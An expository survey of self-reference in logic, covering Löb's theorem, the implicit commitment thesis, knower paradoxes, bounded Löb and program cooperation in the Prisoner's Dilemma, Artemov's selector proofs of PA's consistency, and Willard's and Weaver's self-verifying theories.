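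The derivation is valid, but it gives no reason to believe φ. One must already know that φ is true to know that U is the union of the earlier stages. If φ were false, U would be inconsistent, and so would the stage that proves φ. Pakhomov and colleagues say that Feferman's proof uses descriptions of the same general kind in a more intricate way. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), some routes through the possible descriptions yield every arithmetical truth, but identifying such a route is harder than identifying the truths themselves. Feferman emphasised that the result has limited epistemic significance.

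The sequences need not be long. Pakhomov and colleagues show that orderings of type ωⁿ + 1, for finite n, are enough to reach every truth of arithmetic, with n depending on how many times the sentence alternates between "for all" and "there is". So if any description of the ordering is allowed, the number of steps needed to prove a sentence is a poor measure of its strength. With the natural notations for ordinals, the number of steps does track a theory's strength.

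### Does accepting a theory commit a person to its soundness?

Löb's theorem limits what T proves, but a person who accepts T might still be obliged to accept its reflection principles, which do not follow from T. Walter Dean named this view the implicit commitment thesis in 2014. It says that anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements independent of those axioms. The thesis is appealing because it would be strange to say "I accept PA, but it may well be inconsistent".

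Explaining where the commitment comes from is harder. The natural argument extends the short argument from truth for PA's consistency to everything the theory proves. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, objects that this argument needs a theory of truth, and that the reflection principles follow from T combined with a suitable theory of truth. The commitment is then explicit in the enlarged theory, but we still need to explain why anyone who accepts T must also accept the theory of truth.

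Another argument, a practical one, is that accepting a theory partly means relying on it, and relying on an inconsistent theory would be pointless because it proves everything. Brauer finds this less compelling than it looks, because an inconsistent theory could still work well in practice if its shortest contradiction were too long for anyone to write down. And even if it is sensible to rely on a theory, that is not evidence that the theory is consistent. Some philosophers reply that mathematical inquiry presupposes consistency, and that people are entitled by default to what it presupposes. But entitlement in this sense is weaker than justification, so the conclusion is weaker too.

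Brauer's own argument concerns certainty, which he defines as the absence of mathematical grounds for doubt. Suppose someone is certain of T's axioms. To have grounds to doubt Prov(A) → A, they would need a plausible scenario in which A follows from the axioms but is false. At least one axiom would also be false in that scenario, and they have no grounds to think any axiom might be false. So they have no grounds to doubt Prov(A) → A either. The argument requires the person to understand the axioms through a description they recognise, which excludes contrived descriptions like the one behind U.

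If this is right, anyone who can be certain of T can also be certain of T₁, and then of T₂. Brauer draws the corollary that, for any system whose axioms a program can list, no one can be certain that it proves exactly the statements they can be certain of. If they were, they could also be certain of the system's consistency, which the system does not prove.

The argument depends on a high standard of certainty. If it applied to ordinary justification, it would imply that nobody can ever be justified in accepting an inconsistent theory. That seems false, because Frege presumably had good reasons for the axioms of his system before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

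Łełyk and Nicolai derive a commitment to uniform reflection from two principles that look modest. In simplified form:

- If a weak background theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then accepting T includes accepting "φ(n) for all n".
- If the background theory proves that an efficient procedure converts every derivation in T into a derivation of the same sentence in T*, then whoever accepts T* has all the commitments that come with T.

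Now let T' be T with every sentence Proof(n, A) → A added as an axiom. By the principle about axioms, accepting T' includes accepting Proof(n, A) → A for all n, which is equivalent to Prov(A) → A. But T already proves each of the added axioms, by the two-case argument, and an efficient procedure can produce the derivations. So anyone who accepts T is also committed to Prov(A) → A.

For theories like PA, one can accept either principle alone without adding new theorems. Together they let someone generalise over statements that T proves only one at a time, as if these were axioms, which T itself cannot do. The argument therefore helps locate the commitment, but a person who doubts that accepting T involves this step has a reason to reject one of the principles.

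Dean mainly objects that some people accept a theory for reasons that support nothing stronger. Daniel Isaacson, for example, holds that PA captures exactly the truths one can perceive directly from the concept of a natural number. On this view, Con(PA) is true, but seeing that it is true requires ideas from outside arithmetic. Finitists may say something similar about primitive recursive arithmetic. Dean also points out that reflection principles are generally equivalent to strong forms of transfinite induction, the kind of principle Gentzen needed. It may seem implausible that everyone who accepts PA has tacitly accepted such principles.

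Brauer answers that the finitist lacks a suitable description of the whole theory, so his formulation of the thesis does not apply to the finitist. He concedes that Isaacson's view defeats the fully general thesis and defends a slightly weaker one. *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core* proposes, as a compromise, that accepting a theory always commits one to a fixed set of minimal soundness principles, and that any further commitment depends on why one accepts the theory.

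The thesis is convincing for people who accept PA because they think its axioms are true of the numbers, as most mathematicians probably do. It fails for anyone whose reason for accepting the theory supports only its theorems. Even where the thesis succeeds, adding the commitment as axioms only produces T₁, which cannot endorse its own proofs either.

### Reasoners who think about themselves

The proof of Löb's theorem uses nothing about Prov except D1 to D3 and the sentence L. In 1986 the logician Raymond Smullyan pointed out that one can therefore read Prov(A) as "I believe A". The conditions then describe an idealised reasoner who believes everything logic can establish, believes whatever follows by modus ponens from their other beliefs, and, whenever they believe something, also believes that they believe it. If such a reasoner can entertain sentences like L, Löb's theorem implies that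 if they believe "if I believe A, then A", they will come to believe A.

Suppose a student meets these conditions and believes "if I believe that I will pass, I will pass". Applied to the sentence "if I believe this sentence, I will pass", the argument above leads the student to believe that they will pass, without any information about how well they have prepared. This is harmless if confidence really does bring success. But a reasoner who believed "if I believe A, then A" for every A, out of general trust in their own judgement, would come to believe everything. Smullyan called reasoners "modest" if they believe "if I believe A, then A" only when they believe A.

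Knowledge creates a sharper problem than belief, because by definition what someone knows is true. Write K(A) for "the knower knows A". In 1963 Richard Montague proved that a theory containing enough arithmetic becomes inconsistent if it has a predicate that satisfies two principles:

- Truth: K(A) → A.
- Necessitation: if the theory proves A, it also proves K(A).

Arithmetic supplies a sentence D that is equivalent to K(¬D), which amounts to "the knower knows that this sentence is false". The contradiction takes five lines:

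1. K(¬D) → ¬D (truth)
2. D → ¬D (from 1 and the equivalence)
3. ¬D (from 2)
4. K(¬D) (necessitation, from line 3)
5. D (from 4 and the equivalence)

This is a version of the knower paradox. Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, it does not assume that a reasoner who knows something also knows that they know it. Prov in PA avoids the contradiction because it satisfies necessitation (D1), but PA does not prove every instance of the truth schema, Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ.

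Most logicians responded by treating "necessarily" and "knows" as operators, which attach to a formula as "not" does, instead of as predicates that apply to the code of a sentence. Parent (2016) reports in *A new modal liar* that Montague's argument was the main reason for this, and that Dean has questioned the argument's use of necessitation. Ordinary operator logics remain consistent because they cannot construct D. Using operators is not enough by itself, since Parent derives a contradiction for an operator too, after stipulating a proposition that is equivalent to its own non-necessity.

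Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that this protection does not help in modelling people, who can easily think about sentences such as "if I know that this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2". He shows that the standard logics become inconsistent, or "crash", once they include such sentences. S5, the most common logic of knowledge, includes the truth principle and the principle that someone who does not know A knows that they do not know it. Together these imply that someone who knows A knows that they know it, so S5 satisfies the conditions for Löb's theorem. Since S5 also proves K(K(A) → A), it proves K(A) for every A. Jaakko Hintikka's weaker logic of knowledge, S4, becomes inconsistent for the same reason.

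KD45, the usual logic of belief, assumes that no one believes a contradiction, but not that beliefs are true. Let ⊥ be a contradiction and write B(A) for "the reasoner believes A". The logic proves ¬B(⊥), and therefore B(⊥) → ⊥. By necessitation the reasoner believes this implication, and by Löb's theorem they then believe ⊥. So a reasoner who meets the conditions of Löb's theorem and believes in their own consistency is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applied to beliefs.

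Ahrenbach repairs the logic by dropping the principle that corresponds to D3. In the new logic, people can know or believe something without knowing or believing that they do. Knowledge still implies truth and belief, and no one believes a contradiction. He adds a condition called "reasonable belief", under which someone who believes A does not believe that they don't know A. He rejects the stronger condition that they must believe they know A, because it would bring back the principle he dropped.

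The repair works for belief but not for knowledge. Feferman's 1960 provability predicate, which fails only D3, shows that the basic principles for belief are compatible with self-reference. But Ahrenbach's logic keeps both truth and necessitation for knowledge, and the five-line argument about D uses only those two principles. A reasoner who can think about L can presumably think about D, so the logic blocks Löb's theorem but still becomes inconsistent for the reflective agents it is meant to describe.

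Alexander and Pedersen (2023), in *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic*, drop a different assumption, that the knower knows the truth principle K(A) → A. They keep the principle itself. Line 3 of the paradox depends on the principle, so line 4, which says that the knower knows line 3, no longer follows. They prove that the resulting theory is consistent with the sentence D and stays consistent with a wide range of further principles about knowledge, including the one that Ahrenbach dropped. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) takes a related approach to a knowledge predicate in arithmetic, restricting necessitation so that a weakened form of S4 remains consistent.

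Alexander and Pedersen's knower is in the same position as PA, if PA is sound. Everything the knower knows is true, but the knower does not know this as a general principle. This seems a smaller loss than giving up the principle that whatever is known is true, and it matches what Löb's theorem permits. Another response is to replace full belief with probabilities. All of these results concern idealised reasoners. Actual people do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so someone who thinks "my beliefs are mostly right" will not end up believing everything.

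### Reasoners with limited proof length

Löb's theorem may still matter to reasoners with limited time and memory. Let Provₖ(A) mean "A has a proof of at most k characters". For any fixed k, T proves Provₖ(A) → A, because there are only finitely many texts of that length and T can apply the two-case argument to each. But a derivation that works through every possible text is vastly longer than k characters, so a reasoner restricted to k characters could not produce it this way.

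Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers what happens when the limit varies. He measures proofs in characters because a proof with only three lines could still have a line too long for any computer to store. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Roughly, the theorem says:

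If T proves that Prov_f(k)(p(k)) → p(k) for all k, then there is a number k₀ such that T proves p(k) for all k > k₀.

The obstacle remains even if proof length is limited. If T can show, for every k at once, that p(k) is true whenever it has a short proof, then T already proves p(k) for all large k.

Critch applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players are programs that can read each other's code. One program, FairBot, searches for a proof of length at most k that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

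For large enough k, FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. It may seem that each copy would search for a proof that the other will cooperate, find none, and defect. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, himself included, got the answer wrong at first. To prove that the copies cooperate, let p(k) be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy when the limit is k. If p(k) has a proof within the limit, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. T can prove this implication for all k because it follows from the program's code, and the bounded theorem then yields p(k) for all large enough k.

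FairBot resembles the student whose confidence brings success, because a proof that it will cooperate causes it to cooperate. A proof in PA that there are infinitely many twin primes would not cause there to be infinitely many. Two versions of FairBot also cooperate when their code differs, provided that their limits are large enough. An earlier program in this literature cooperated only with exact copies of itself, so adding a comment to one copy made it defect.

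## Proving consistency one derivation at a time

If PA is consistent, then for each number n it proves that n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1. Each of these proofs needs only a finite calculation. But PA does not prove Con(PA), the single sentence that covers all these cases. Since 2019 the logician Sergei Artemov has argued that a proof can cover them all in another way, and that PA can therefore prove its own consistency.

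The separate proofs are no evidence that PA is consistent because, as Grobner points out, an inconsistent theory also has them. If Artemov's proof is worth more than the separate proofs, it must be because of how it connects the statements they prove.

### Contradictions with infinitely long proofs

A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms are true, and PA proves exactly the sentences that are true in every model. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form the standard model. We get a non-standard model by adding a new constant c to PA's language, along with the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A derivation uses only finitely many of these axioms, and those are all true if c is a large enough ordinary number, so no derivation ends in a contradiction. The extended theory is therefore consistent, and every consistent first-order theory has a model. In any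 model of this theory, c stands for an element greater than every ordinary number.

If PA is consistent, then by the second incompleteness theorem it stays consistent when we add ¬Con(PA) as an axiom, so PA has a model in which Con(PA) is false. In that model, a non-standard element satisfies the formula Proof(x, 0 = 1). Artemov calls this element a "monster" proof. It counts as a derivation inside the model, but seen from outside it has infinitely many symbols, so nobody could write it down. No formula of arithmetic separates the ordinary numbers from the rest of a non-standard model, so we cannot restrict Con(PA) to real derivations.

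### What PA can prove about its own parts

A real derivation uses only finitely many axioms. In 1952 Andrzej Mostowski proved that PA proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. Let PAₙ be the theory with only the first n axioms of PA. Then for each n, PA ⊢ Con(PAₙ).

The proof relies on truth. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but some formulas define truth for sentences of limited complexity, measured by how often a sentence alternates between "for all" and "there is". For each number m there is a formula Trₘ such that PA proves

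Trₘ(A) ↔ A

for every sentence A of complexity up to m. These formulas grow with m, because each extra alternation in A requires another in the definition. To prove PAₙ consistent, choose an m large enough for its axioms and argue in PA:

1. Any derivation in PAₙ can pass through formulas more complicated than the axioms. A standard theorem of logic, cut elimination, converts a derivation of 0 = 1 into one whose formulas all have complexity at most m.
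2. The axioms satisfy Trₘ, and the rules lead only from formulas that satisfy Trₘ to others that do.
3. By induction on the number of lines, every line of the converted derivation satisfies Trₘ.
4. But 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trₘ, so no derivation in PAₙ ends in 0 = 1.

It follows that no finite list of axioms could replace PA's infinite list, since PA would then prove Con(PA). The theorem also implies that, for each ordinary n, Con(PAₙ) is true in every model of PA, so the monster must use axioms beyond the first n, however large n is.

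Pavel Pudlák (1986) measured how long proofs of a similar kind have to be, namely proofs in PA that no derivation of a contradiction in PA has m symbols or fewer. One could prove such a statement by checking every text of up to m symbols, but even with a two-symbol alphabet there are more than 10³⁰ texts of 100 symbols. Pudlák showed that PA has proofs of these statements whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of m. Grobner reports that the result also covers ZF, the usual axioms of set theory.

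PA even proves Mostowski's result in its general form, that for every n, PA proves Con(PAₙ). Since every derivation in PA belongs to some PAₙ, PA could prove Con(PA) if it could also step from "Con(PAₙ) is provable" to Con(PAₙ) itself, for all n at once. That step is a reflection principle, which PA lacks.

### Selector proofs

Artemov's proposal omits that step. He observes that mathematicians already regard PA as proving some results that are not single sentences of PA. One is complete induction, which says that if a number has a property whenever all smaller numbers have it, then every number has it. In PA this is an infinite series of sentences, one for each formula ψ that could express the property. The textbook proof takes an arbitrary ψ and applies ordinary induction to the formula "every number below x satisfies ψ". The proof consists of a method for deriving each sentence in the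 series and the observation that the method always works.

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, turns this practice into a definition. A selector proof of a series F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on in a theory T consists of:

- a selector, which is a computable function s that gives, for each n, a derivation of Fₙ in T;
- a verifier, which is a derivation in T of the statement ∀x Proof(s(x), Fₓ).

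The selector s and the verifier are both finite, and a computer can check whether a given pair qualifies as a selector proof. Selector proofs add no theorems to PA. For any particular n, the verifier shows that s(n) codes a derivation of Fₙ. PA also proves that if that particular number codes a derivation of Fₙ, then Fₙ holds, so PA proves Fₙ in the ordinary way.

The verifier is needed to answer an objection that the mathematician Timothy Chow raised on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list in 2019. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, PA proves each instance by calculation. So if proving every instance were enough, a proof of the conjecture by any method, however advanced, would show that it is provable by elementary means. Artemov replied that his principle did not have this consequence, because an argument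 from truth in the standard model does not count as an elementary proof. The definition of a selector proof makes this reply precise, because even if Goldbach's conjecture is true, PA might be unable to prove that the calculation succeeds for every even number.

### Artemov's proof for PA

Given any derivation D in PA, Artemov's selector writes out a proof that D does not end in 0 = 1:

1. Find an n such that every formula in D has complexity at most n.
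2. Prove that the axioms in D satisfy Trₙ and that the rules preserve this property.
3. Go through D line by line, concluding that each line satisfies Trₙ.
4. Prove that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trₙ, and conclude that it is not a line of D.

The argument resembles Mostowski's, but here the choice of truth definition comes after D is known, so there is no need to simplify D first. All the steps are mechanical, and PA can prove that they always succeed:

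PA ⊢ ∀x Proof(s(x), ¬Proof(x, 0 = 1))

Each derivation has its own truth definition. Artemov (2019) notes in *The Provability of Consistency*, the first version of this work, that the second incompleteness theorem rules out using a single formula for all derivations. If PA could prove that every line of every derivation satisfies a single formula I, and that 0 = 1 does not, it would prove Con(PA).

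Artemov presents this as a proof of PA's consistency within PA. In his November 2026 survey, he concludes that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem, that no system can prove its own consistency, is false. He also argues that the result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI, and undercuts J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human minds have an advantage over any consistent machine.

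Artemov also claims Hilbert as a predecessor. He quotes Richard Zach's description, in which Hilbert wanted an operation that transforms any derivation into a special form, plus proofs that the operation always succeeds and that no derivation in this form can prove an inconsistency. This plan has the two parts of a selector proof. But if the operation leaves the last line unchanged, Hilbert's two proofs together show that no derivation ends in a contradiction. Carried out in PA, they would prove Con(PA), so the resemblance is only partial.

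### Is Con(PA) too strong?

As part of his case, Artemov (2025) argues in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* that Con(PA) is the wrong sentence to ask about. He argues that Hilbert's question concerned real derivations, which are finite and have ordinary numbers as codes, whereas in a non-standard model the "for all x" in Con(PA) also ranges over non-standard numbers. Adding Con(PA) to PA also yields a stronger theory, while adding the series of separate statements, one for each ordinary number, yields nothing new because PA already proves them.

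These facts are correct, but they apply to almost any general statement. In a non-standard model, the "for all" in a sentence of PA ranges over non-standard elements too. If that disqualified Con(PA) as a statement about all derivations, it would also disqualify PA's version of Goldbach's conjecture as a statement about all even numbers. When the variables range over the ordinary numbers, as intended, Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent.

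The same paper contains a result that counts against its conclusion. To compare the series with Con(PA) inside PA, Artemov uses a truth definition for simple formulas to write "every member of the series is true" as one arithmetical sentence. He then proves in PA that this sentence is equivalent to Con(PA), so PA cannot prove it. The verifier in his selector proof establishes that every member is provable, and inferring that every member is true again requires a reflection principle.

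### A selector that works for inconsistent theories

A much simpler selector also meets the definition. Given a number n, it first checks whether n codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in T.

- If n does not, the selector turns the check itself into a derivation of "n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1".
- If n does, the selector takes that derivation of 0 = 1 and extends it to a derivation of the same statement, which is possible because everything follows from 0 = 1.

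T can prove that one of these cases always applies and that each gives the required derivation. Grobner shows that this works for any theory that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. The theory need not be consistent. For example, let T be PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom, and let n code the derivation whose only line is 0 = 1. Given n, the selector returns a derivation, correct at every step, of the false statement that n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1.

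The underlying argument goes back to the first debate about Artemov's work. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Heck (2019) used the same two cases to show that for every theory T containing a little arithmetic, IΣ₁ (the fragment of PA with limited induction) proves that for every n, T proves that n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1. Heck, who credits Albert Visser with most of the technical facts, compared this notion of consistency to Rosser's, which is also too weak to exclude inconsistent theories. Artemov (2019), replying under the same title, objected that Heck had misunderstood him and said he had discussed this notion only to contrast it with his own. Heck answered that Artemov's proof was just an informal proof of an informal version of the same statement.

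Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, proved a theorem that explains why the simple selector exists. Suppose that a calculation can decide whether any given number has the property F. Then for a theory like PA:

T has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when T ⊢ Con(T) → ∀x F(x).

First, suppose that T has a selector proof. If F(x) were false for some x, T could prove ¬F(x) by calculation and would also prove F(x), so T would be inconsistent. We can formalize this argument in T, so T proves the implication. Conversely, suppose that T proves the implication, and take any x. If F(x) is true, a calculation proves it. If F(x) is false, then T is inconsistent by the implication, so it proves every statement, including F(x).

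Let F(x) be "x does not code a derivation of 0 = 1 in T". Then ∀x F(x) is Con(T), and the condition becomes Con(T) → Con(T), which every theory proves. The existence of a selector proof of T's consistency is therefore no evidence about T. Gadsby does not take sides on whether Artemov's proof should count as a proof of consistency, but the theorem means that any argument that it should must rest on more than the formal definition.

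### The demand for a genuine argument

Artemov describes the simple selector in his 2024 paper. He accepts that it proves the series of statements but denies that it proves consistency. In his view, a consistency proof needs two stages. The first is a "contentual" proof, an ordinary mathematical argument about the properties of derivations. The second formalises that argument in PA, which confirms that it uses only PA's axioms. The simple selector lacks the first stage. If n did code a contradiction, the selector would supply what Artemov calls a "fake proof" that n did not.

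He adds that logicians already rely on this kind of informal judgement when they reject Rosser's consistency statement. That is a fair reply if the only complaint is that the demand is informal. Grobner adopts a similar distinction in the July 2026 version of his paper. He calls the simple construction "scheme-level" and reserves "selector-proof of consistency" for constructions that find the finitely many axioms a derivation uses and apply a proof that those axioms are consistent. He shows that PA, ZF and their extensions all have selector proofs in this stricter sense.

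The stricter requirement probably does not exclude inconsistent theories. Artemov applies his construction to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, and none of the steps uses the theory's consistency. The construction therefore applies to our earlier example, PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1, in which 0 = 1 has a one-line derivation D. The theory proves that this line satisfies Trₙ, because the line is an axiom. It also proves that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trₙ, because PA proves that. By valid steps, the theory thus reaches the false conclusion that 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

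PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA) is a subtler case. This theory is consistent if PA is, yet it proves its own inconsistency. By Artemov's construction, it also has a selector proof that 0 does not code a derivation of a contradiction in the theory, that 1 does not, and so on.

Artemov would presumably say that the argument fails as a contentual proof when the axioms are absurd, since nobody would be convinced by reasoning that starts from 0 = 1. But then the argument persuades because the reader accepts the axioms. He comes close to agreeing when he writes that the value of such a proof depends on how much people trust T. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked a question that illustrates the same point with a more plausible theory. Let U be the union of the theories that result from adding consistency statements to PA one after another. Any derivation in U belongs to one of these theories,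 and the consistency of that theory is an axiom of U, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. This argument consists mostly of looking up the required conclusion among the axioms. When Vardi asked what was wrong with it as a proof, within U, of U's consistency, Artemov answered that it was a perfectly good selector proof.

For someone who accepts PA, Artemov's proof has one advantage over the short argument from the truth of PA's axioms. For each derivation, it needs only a limited definition of truth that PA can supply. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because reading a derivation's last line is a quicker way to confirm that it does not end in 0 = 1. Artemov's proof would be more useful if it justified confidence in derivations that nobody has examined yet, but that requires the general statement that no derivation in PA ends in 0 = 1.

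### What Gödel's theorem rules out

Artemov's second reply identifies exactly which selector proofs the second incompleteness theorem forbids. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls a selector proof in PA "compact" if PA can prove that all the derivations s(0), s(1), s(2) and so on use axioms from one finite part of PA. Gadsby showed that a series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on has a compact selector proof exactly when PA proves ∀x F(x). In one direction, PA proves the reflection principle for each of its finite parts, so if it proves that every F(x) is provable in some fixed finite part, it can conclude ∀x F(x). In the other direction, an ordinary proof of ∀x F(x) uses finitely many axioms, which are enough to derive every instance.

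A compact selector proof of PA's consistency would therefore prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out. Non-compact proofs remain possible. Artemov's proof is non-compact because more complicated derivations need more complicated truth definitions, and proving facts about those definitions requires ever more of the induction axioms. The distinction explains well why his proof does not yield the general statement Con(PA), and it answers the logician Lev Beklemishev's question about which consistency proofs the theorem prohibits.

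But non-compactness doesn't make a proof more convincing. The simple two-case selector is non-compact too. If PA is consistent, no number codes a derivation of 0 = 1, so the second case never arises and every derivation the selector produces fits into a small finite part of PA. The selector still fails the definition of compactness because PA cannot prove that the second case never arises.

### How far the method reaches

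In February 2019, soon after Artemov's first paper, Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently found that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), which is PA with its consistency statement added as an axiom. The proof is short with Gadsby's theorem. If PA had such a selector proof, it would prove that Con(PA) implies the consistency of PA + Con(PA). Then PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency statement, and by the second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

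If PA + Con(PA) is consistent, the three ways of proving a series come apart like this:

| What PA has to prove | Consistency of PA | Consistency of PA + Con(PA) |
|---|---|---|
| Each statement separately | Yes | Yes |
| That a selector gives a proof of each statement | Yes | No |
| One sentence covering all cases | No | No |

Because of this limit, selector proofs do not make every true statement of the form "all numbers have property F" provable, even when F is decidable. One exception is the consistency of PA + Con(PA).

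PA can still give selector proofs for some theories slightly stronger than itself. One such theory adds to PA a "slow" consistency statement, roughly that PAₙ is consistent for every n at which a certain extremely fast-growing function has a value. PA cannot prove this statement, nor can it prove that the function always has a value. Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov constructed a selector for a theory of this kind and used it to prove that if PA is consistent, so is the stronger theory. Here the condition in Gadsby's theorem is informative rather than trivial. Selector proofs are useful for proving that one theory is consistent if another is, whatever one thinks of Artemov's philosophical claim.

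Selector proofs do not give Hilbert the proof he wanted, in a weak and trusted theory, that a stronger and more doubtful one is consistent. Suppose F is a finite part of PA with enough arithmetic for Gadsby's theorem to apply. If F had a selector proof of PA's consistency, F would prove Con(F) → Con(PA). PA contains F and, by Mostowski's theorem, proves Con(F), so PA would prove Con(PA). Artemov says that proving the consistency of ZF in PA remains out of reach, but he believes he has rescued the other half of Hilbert's programme, proving each theory's consistency within that theory.

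### What is still in dispute

The debate is about whether the selector proof counts as a proof of PA's consistency in PA. Nobody in it disputes that the selector exists, that PA verifies it, or that PA, if consistent, does not prove Con(PA). In *Forward*, another post to the mailing list, Chow (2019) wrote that similar facts about finite parts of PA and ZF had long been known, and that he saw no new philosophical insight in Artemov's use of them. Cheng is more sympathetic and concludes that the work vindicates Hilbert's programme "to some extent". Grobner takes a position in between, holding that a theory T can treat its own consistency uniformly in more than one sense, and that Gödel's theorem excludes only the strongest of these, in which T proves Con(T).

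Grobner's position fits the mathematics best. Artemov has shown that "no consistency proof of a system can be formalised in that system" is too loose a summary of Gödel's theorem, and that anyone who states it should specify the form of the proof. His stronger claim, that PA proves its own consistency, depends on inferring from "each of these statements is provable in PA" that they are all true. Someone who trusts PA will accept that inference, but it cannot be carried out within PA.

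The same gap affects the claim about provers and AI. In Artemov's example of how a system could use his result, PA proves ∀x F(x), where F is decidable, and someone asks why F(17) should be true. If it were false, PA would also prove ¬F(17), and the two proofs would combine into a derivation of 0 = 1 with some code k. Artemov says the selector proof rules this out, because s(k) is a proof in PA that k codes no such derivation. But if k did code one, the selector would still return s(k), and s(k) would still pass a line-by-line check. So a prover that uses s(k) to conclude that k codes no such derivation already relies on the soundness of proofs in PA.

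## Theories designed to prove their own consistency

Artemov leaves PA unchanged and argues about what counts as a proof of its consistency. Others change the theory so that Gödel's theorem no longer prevents it from proving its own consistency. Dan Willard removed some of the arithmetic, Nik Weaver added a predicate meaning "assertible", and Bryan Ford restricted classical logic.

### Willard: arithmetic without guaranteed products

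In PA, addition and multiplication are basic operations, so any two numbers automatically have a sum and a product. Willard's theories start from operations such as subtraction and division, which never give a number larger than the one they are applied to. Multiplication becomes a relation between three numbers. If division rounds down, z is the product of two non-zero numbers x and y when:

z/x = y and (z − 1)/x < y

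For example, 6 is the product of 2 and 3 because 6/2 = 3, while 5/2 rounds down to 2. Willard's *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) points out that one can still state the associative and distributive laws using division in this way. But the theories do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product. The earliest versions also do not prove that every pair has a sum, though later ones do.

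Products matter because Gödel's proof needs large numbers. Adding a number to itself makes it one binary digit longer, whereas multiplying it by itself roughly doubles the number of digits. With an economical coding, the number of digits in a code is proportional to the length of the text. Gödel's sentence G is built using the function s, which puts a formula's own code number into the formula. This makes the text about twice as long, so the new code is roughly the square of the old one. A theory that cannot prove every number has a square therefore cannot prove that s(x) exists for every x.

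The theory can still form particular self-referential sentences, such as Willard's consistency axiom, because it can calculate the result of the substitution for a single formula. The difficulty is with general claims about derivations. D2 requires joining two derivations into one, and the code of the result is roughly the product of their codes. D3 requires a derivation showing that n codes a derivation, and this is longer than the derivation that n codes. Without products, the theory cannot prove in general that these longer derivations exist, so lines 3 to 5 of Gödel's argument are no longer available.

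For ordinary derivations, this isn't enough to avoid the theorem. Robert Solovay, building on work by Pudlák, found another proof that covers even theories whose only guarantee of larger numbers is that every number has a successor. Willard's consistency statements therefore concern a more restricted kind of proof, the semantic tableau. A tableau proves A by assuming ¬A and breaking formulas into their parts, branching wherever there are alternatives, until every branch contains a contradiction. It has no modus ponens, so one cannot prove a lemma and then use it. Tableaux prove the same theorems as ordinary derivations, but the proofs are sometimes enormously longer.

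Willard allowed some lemmas. His "Tab-1" method permits lemmas of the form "every number has property P" or "some number has property P", where a calculation can check P. Given any theory A in his language, he constructs a new theory that proves every statement of the form "every number has property P" that A proves. The new theory also proves that no two of its own Tab-1 proofs establish such a statement and its negation. Since A can be as strong as a version of PA, the new theory can prove a great deal about numbers, including facts about products when the products exist.

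Slightly stronger assumptions bring the second incompleteness theorem back:

| What the theory proves about operations | Kind of proof its consistency statement covers | Can it prove the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Sums always exist | Tableaux with simple lemmas (Tab-1) | Yes, in Willard's theories |
| Sums always exist | Tableaux with lemmas that have one more alternation of "for all" and "there is" (Tab-2) | No |
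| Products always exist | Tableaux without lemmas | No, for most theories |
| Successors always exist | Ordinary derivations | No |

Willard's *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) describes an even narrower gap. No consistent extension of the axioms Ax-3 proves its own consistency for tableaux, but at least one does for Herbrand-style proofs, a close relative of tableaux. Some tableaux are exponentially shorter than the corresponding Herbrand-style proofs. A contradiction with a short tableau might therefore have a Herbrand-style proof so long that the theory cannot prove it exists, which makes ruling out the Herbrand-style proof a weaker claim.

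Each of Willard's theories proves its own consistency in one line, because that consistency is one of its axioms. The axiom is roughly "there is no proof of a contradiction from the other axioms together with this sentence". Kleene, Rogers and Jeroslow had already noticed that such a sentence is easy to write down, but that adding it to a theory may make the theory inconsistent. The difficult part for Willard was proving, from outside the theories, that they are consistent if ordinary arithmetic is.

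### Weaver: assertible, but not therefore true

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, keeps all of PA's arithmetic and its provability predicate, and adds a predicate, □, where □A means that A is assertible. A sentence is assertible if someone can affirm it on logically conclusive grounds. Assertibility differs from derivability in PA, since someone who knows that every theorem of PA is assertible has conclusive grounds for Con(PA).

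The main principles for □ are:

- Capture: A → □A.
- Modus ponens: □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Generality: if □A(n) holds for every number n, then □(A(n) for every n).

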